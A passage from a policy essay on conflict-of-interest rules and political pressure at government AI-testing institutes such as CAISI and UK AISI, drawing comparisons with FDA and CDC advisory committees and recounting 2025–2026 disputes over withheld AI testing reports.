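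The finding came partly from Lurie, a long-time critic of the FDA's advisers who had also led the 2006 study of FDA votes, although he had worked at the agency in between. The main weakness is that the data include only what members reported. Kennedy's defenders could cite Science's investigation as evidence that disclosure forms omit some interests. But if Kennedy suspected hidden payments, he could have ordered a check of each member's finances. The CDC had already made that easier by publishing members' disclosures online in March 2025, three months before the dismissals. Its rules also expected members to sit out deliberations and votes on any product for which they had a current conflict. Dismissing everyone removed the members who had nothing to declare along with the few who did.

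Democrats on the Senate health committee opened an investigation and accused the new advisory committee of basing its recommendations on "pseudoscience", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'*. The dismissals were also part of a wider change in how the health department gets advice. FDA committees met on only 15 days in 2025, a 63% reduction, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*. A researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) said the administration had instead convened ad hoc panels on its favourite topics, with apparent "intellectual conflicts of interest" (bias rather than financial interests).

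AI bodies could make their conflict rules harder to misuse by requiring any official who removes someone to name the person and the interest, and to explain why a recusal wouldn't be enough. The FDA publishes similar details when it lets a member with a conflict stay. Under this requirement, the Commerce Department would have had to give its reasons for removing Collin Burns, if Burns had already started work.

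### What outsiders can check at the AI institutes

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department's inspector general and the GAO can audit it. UK AISI is also part of a government department, so the National Audit Office and parliamentary committees can examine it. These are general powers, and their existence doesn't show that anyone has ever checked a tester's shareholdings against the models that person tested.

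Outsiders can read Ian Hogarth's conditions as chair of UK AISI, and they can request waivers and senior officials' financial reports at CAISI. To judge whether an interest affected a test, they also need to see the result. Seeing results has become much harder in the United States. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Congress began asking about the halt in August.

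There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how well a model can break into computer systems might help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding everything. A description of how testing works should be much less sensitive than a list of a model's weaknesses. Yet CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and didn't release it. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September, but in November a White House office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

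No published study appears to have examined whether AI advisers' interests affect their advice. The closest work is about researchers' publications. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an influential paper that called for AI policy to rest on more evidence, and found that five of its 17 authors had for-profit industry affiliations that the paper didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. Readers could have looked up most of these jobs, but the paper should have disclosed them. The finding doesn't show that the jobs shaped the paper's argument, which the other 12 authors also endorsed.

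*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers a much larger body of work on language technology, but it too is about authors, not government advisers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies not only pay for a lot of the research but also control much of the data that researchers need to study their products. An adviser with no shares or industry grants may still depend on a company for access to data.

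A study like Pham-Kanter's, which needed thousands of recorded votes and a record of each voter's interests, would be very difficult to do for AI. The UN AI Panel's members write a joint report, and the institutes' testers don't vote. More practically, an institute could give the same test results to two groups of its own staff, one with past ties to the developer and one without, and compare their conclusions.

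### Pressure from above

Financial declarations would not reveal the kind of problem that CAISI, now called CAISSI, had by November 2026. The centre had no permanent director, and the head of its parent body, NIST, was filling in. According to ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked at the centre.

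Critics feared that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because a centre with such a small budget might well benefit from a powerful patron but would then have more to lose by annoying that patron.

Conflict-of-interest rules can't do much about political pressure, because they deal with private interests and the pressure comes from people within the government who are entitled to instruct the adviser. Suppose Adviser A had sold every share, cut all ties with Anthropic and joined CAISSI. If someone at the White House wanted a softer report on a model, Section 208 would not apply to the request, and A would have no financial interest to declare. A might give in to keep the job. Strict conflict rules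 could make this worse if they left the institute with staff who had nowhere else to work.

Protection against political pressure has to come from other rules, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal and a duty to publish. The FDA can overrule its committees, as it did over condoliase, but the public can see when it does. If CAISSI had to publish at least a short summary of each verdict before the White House could respond, an official who wanted a different answer would have to disagree in public.
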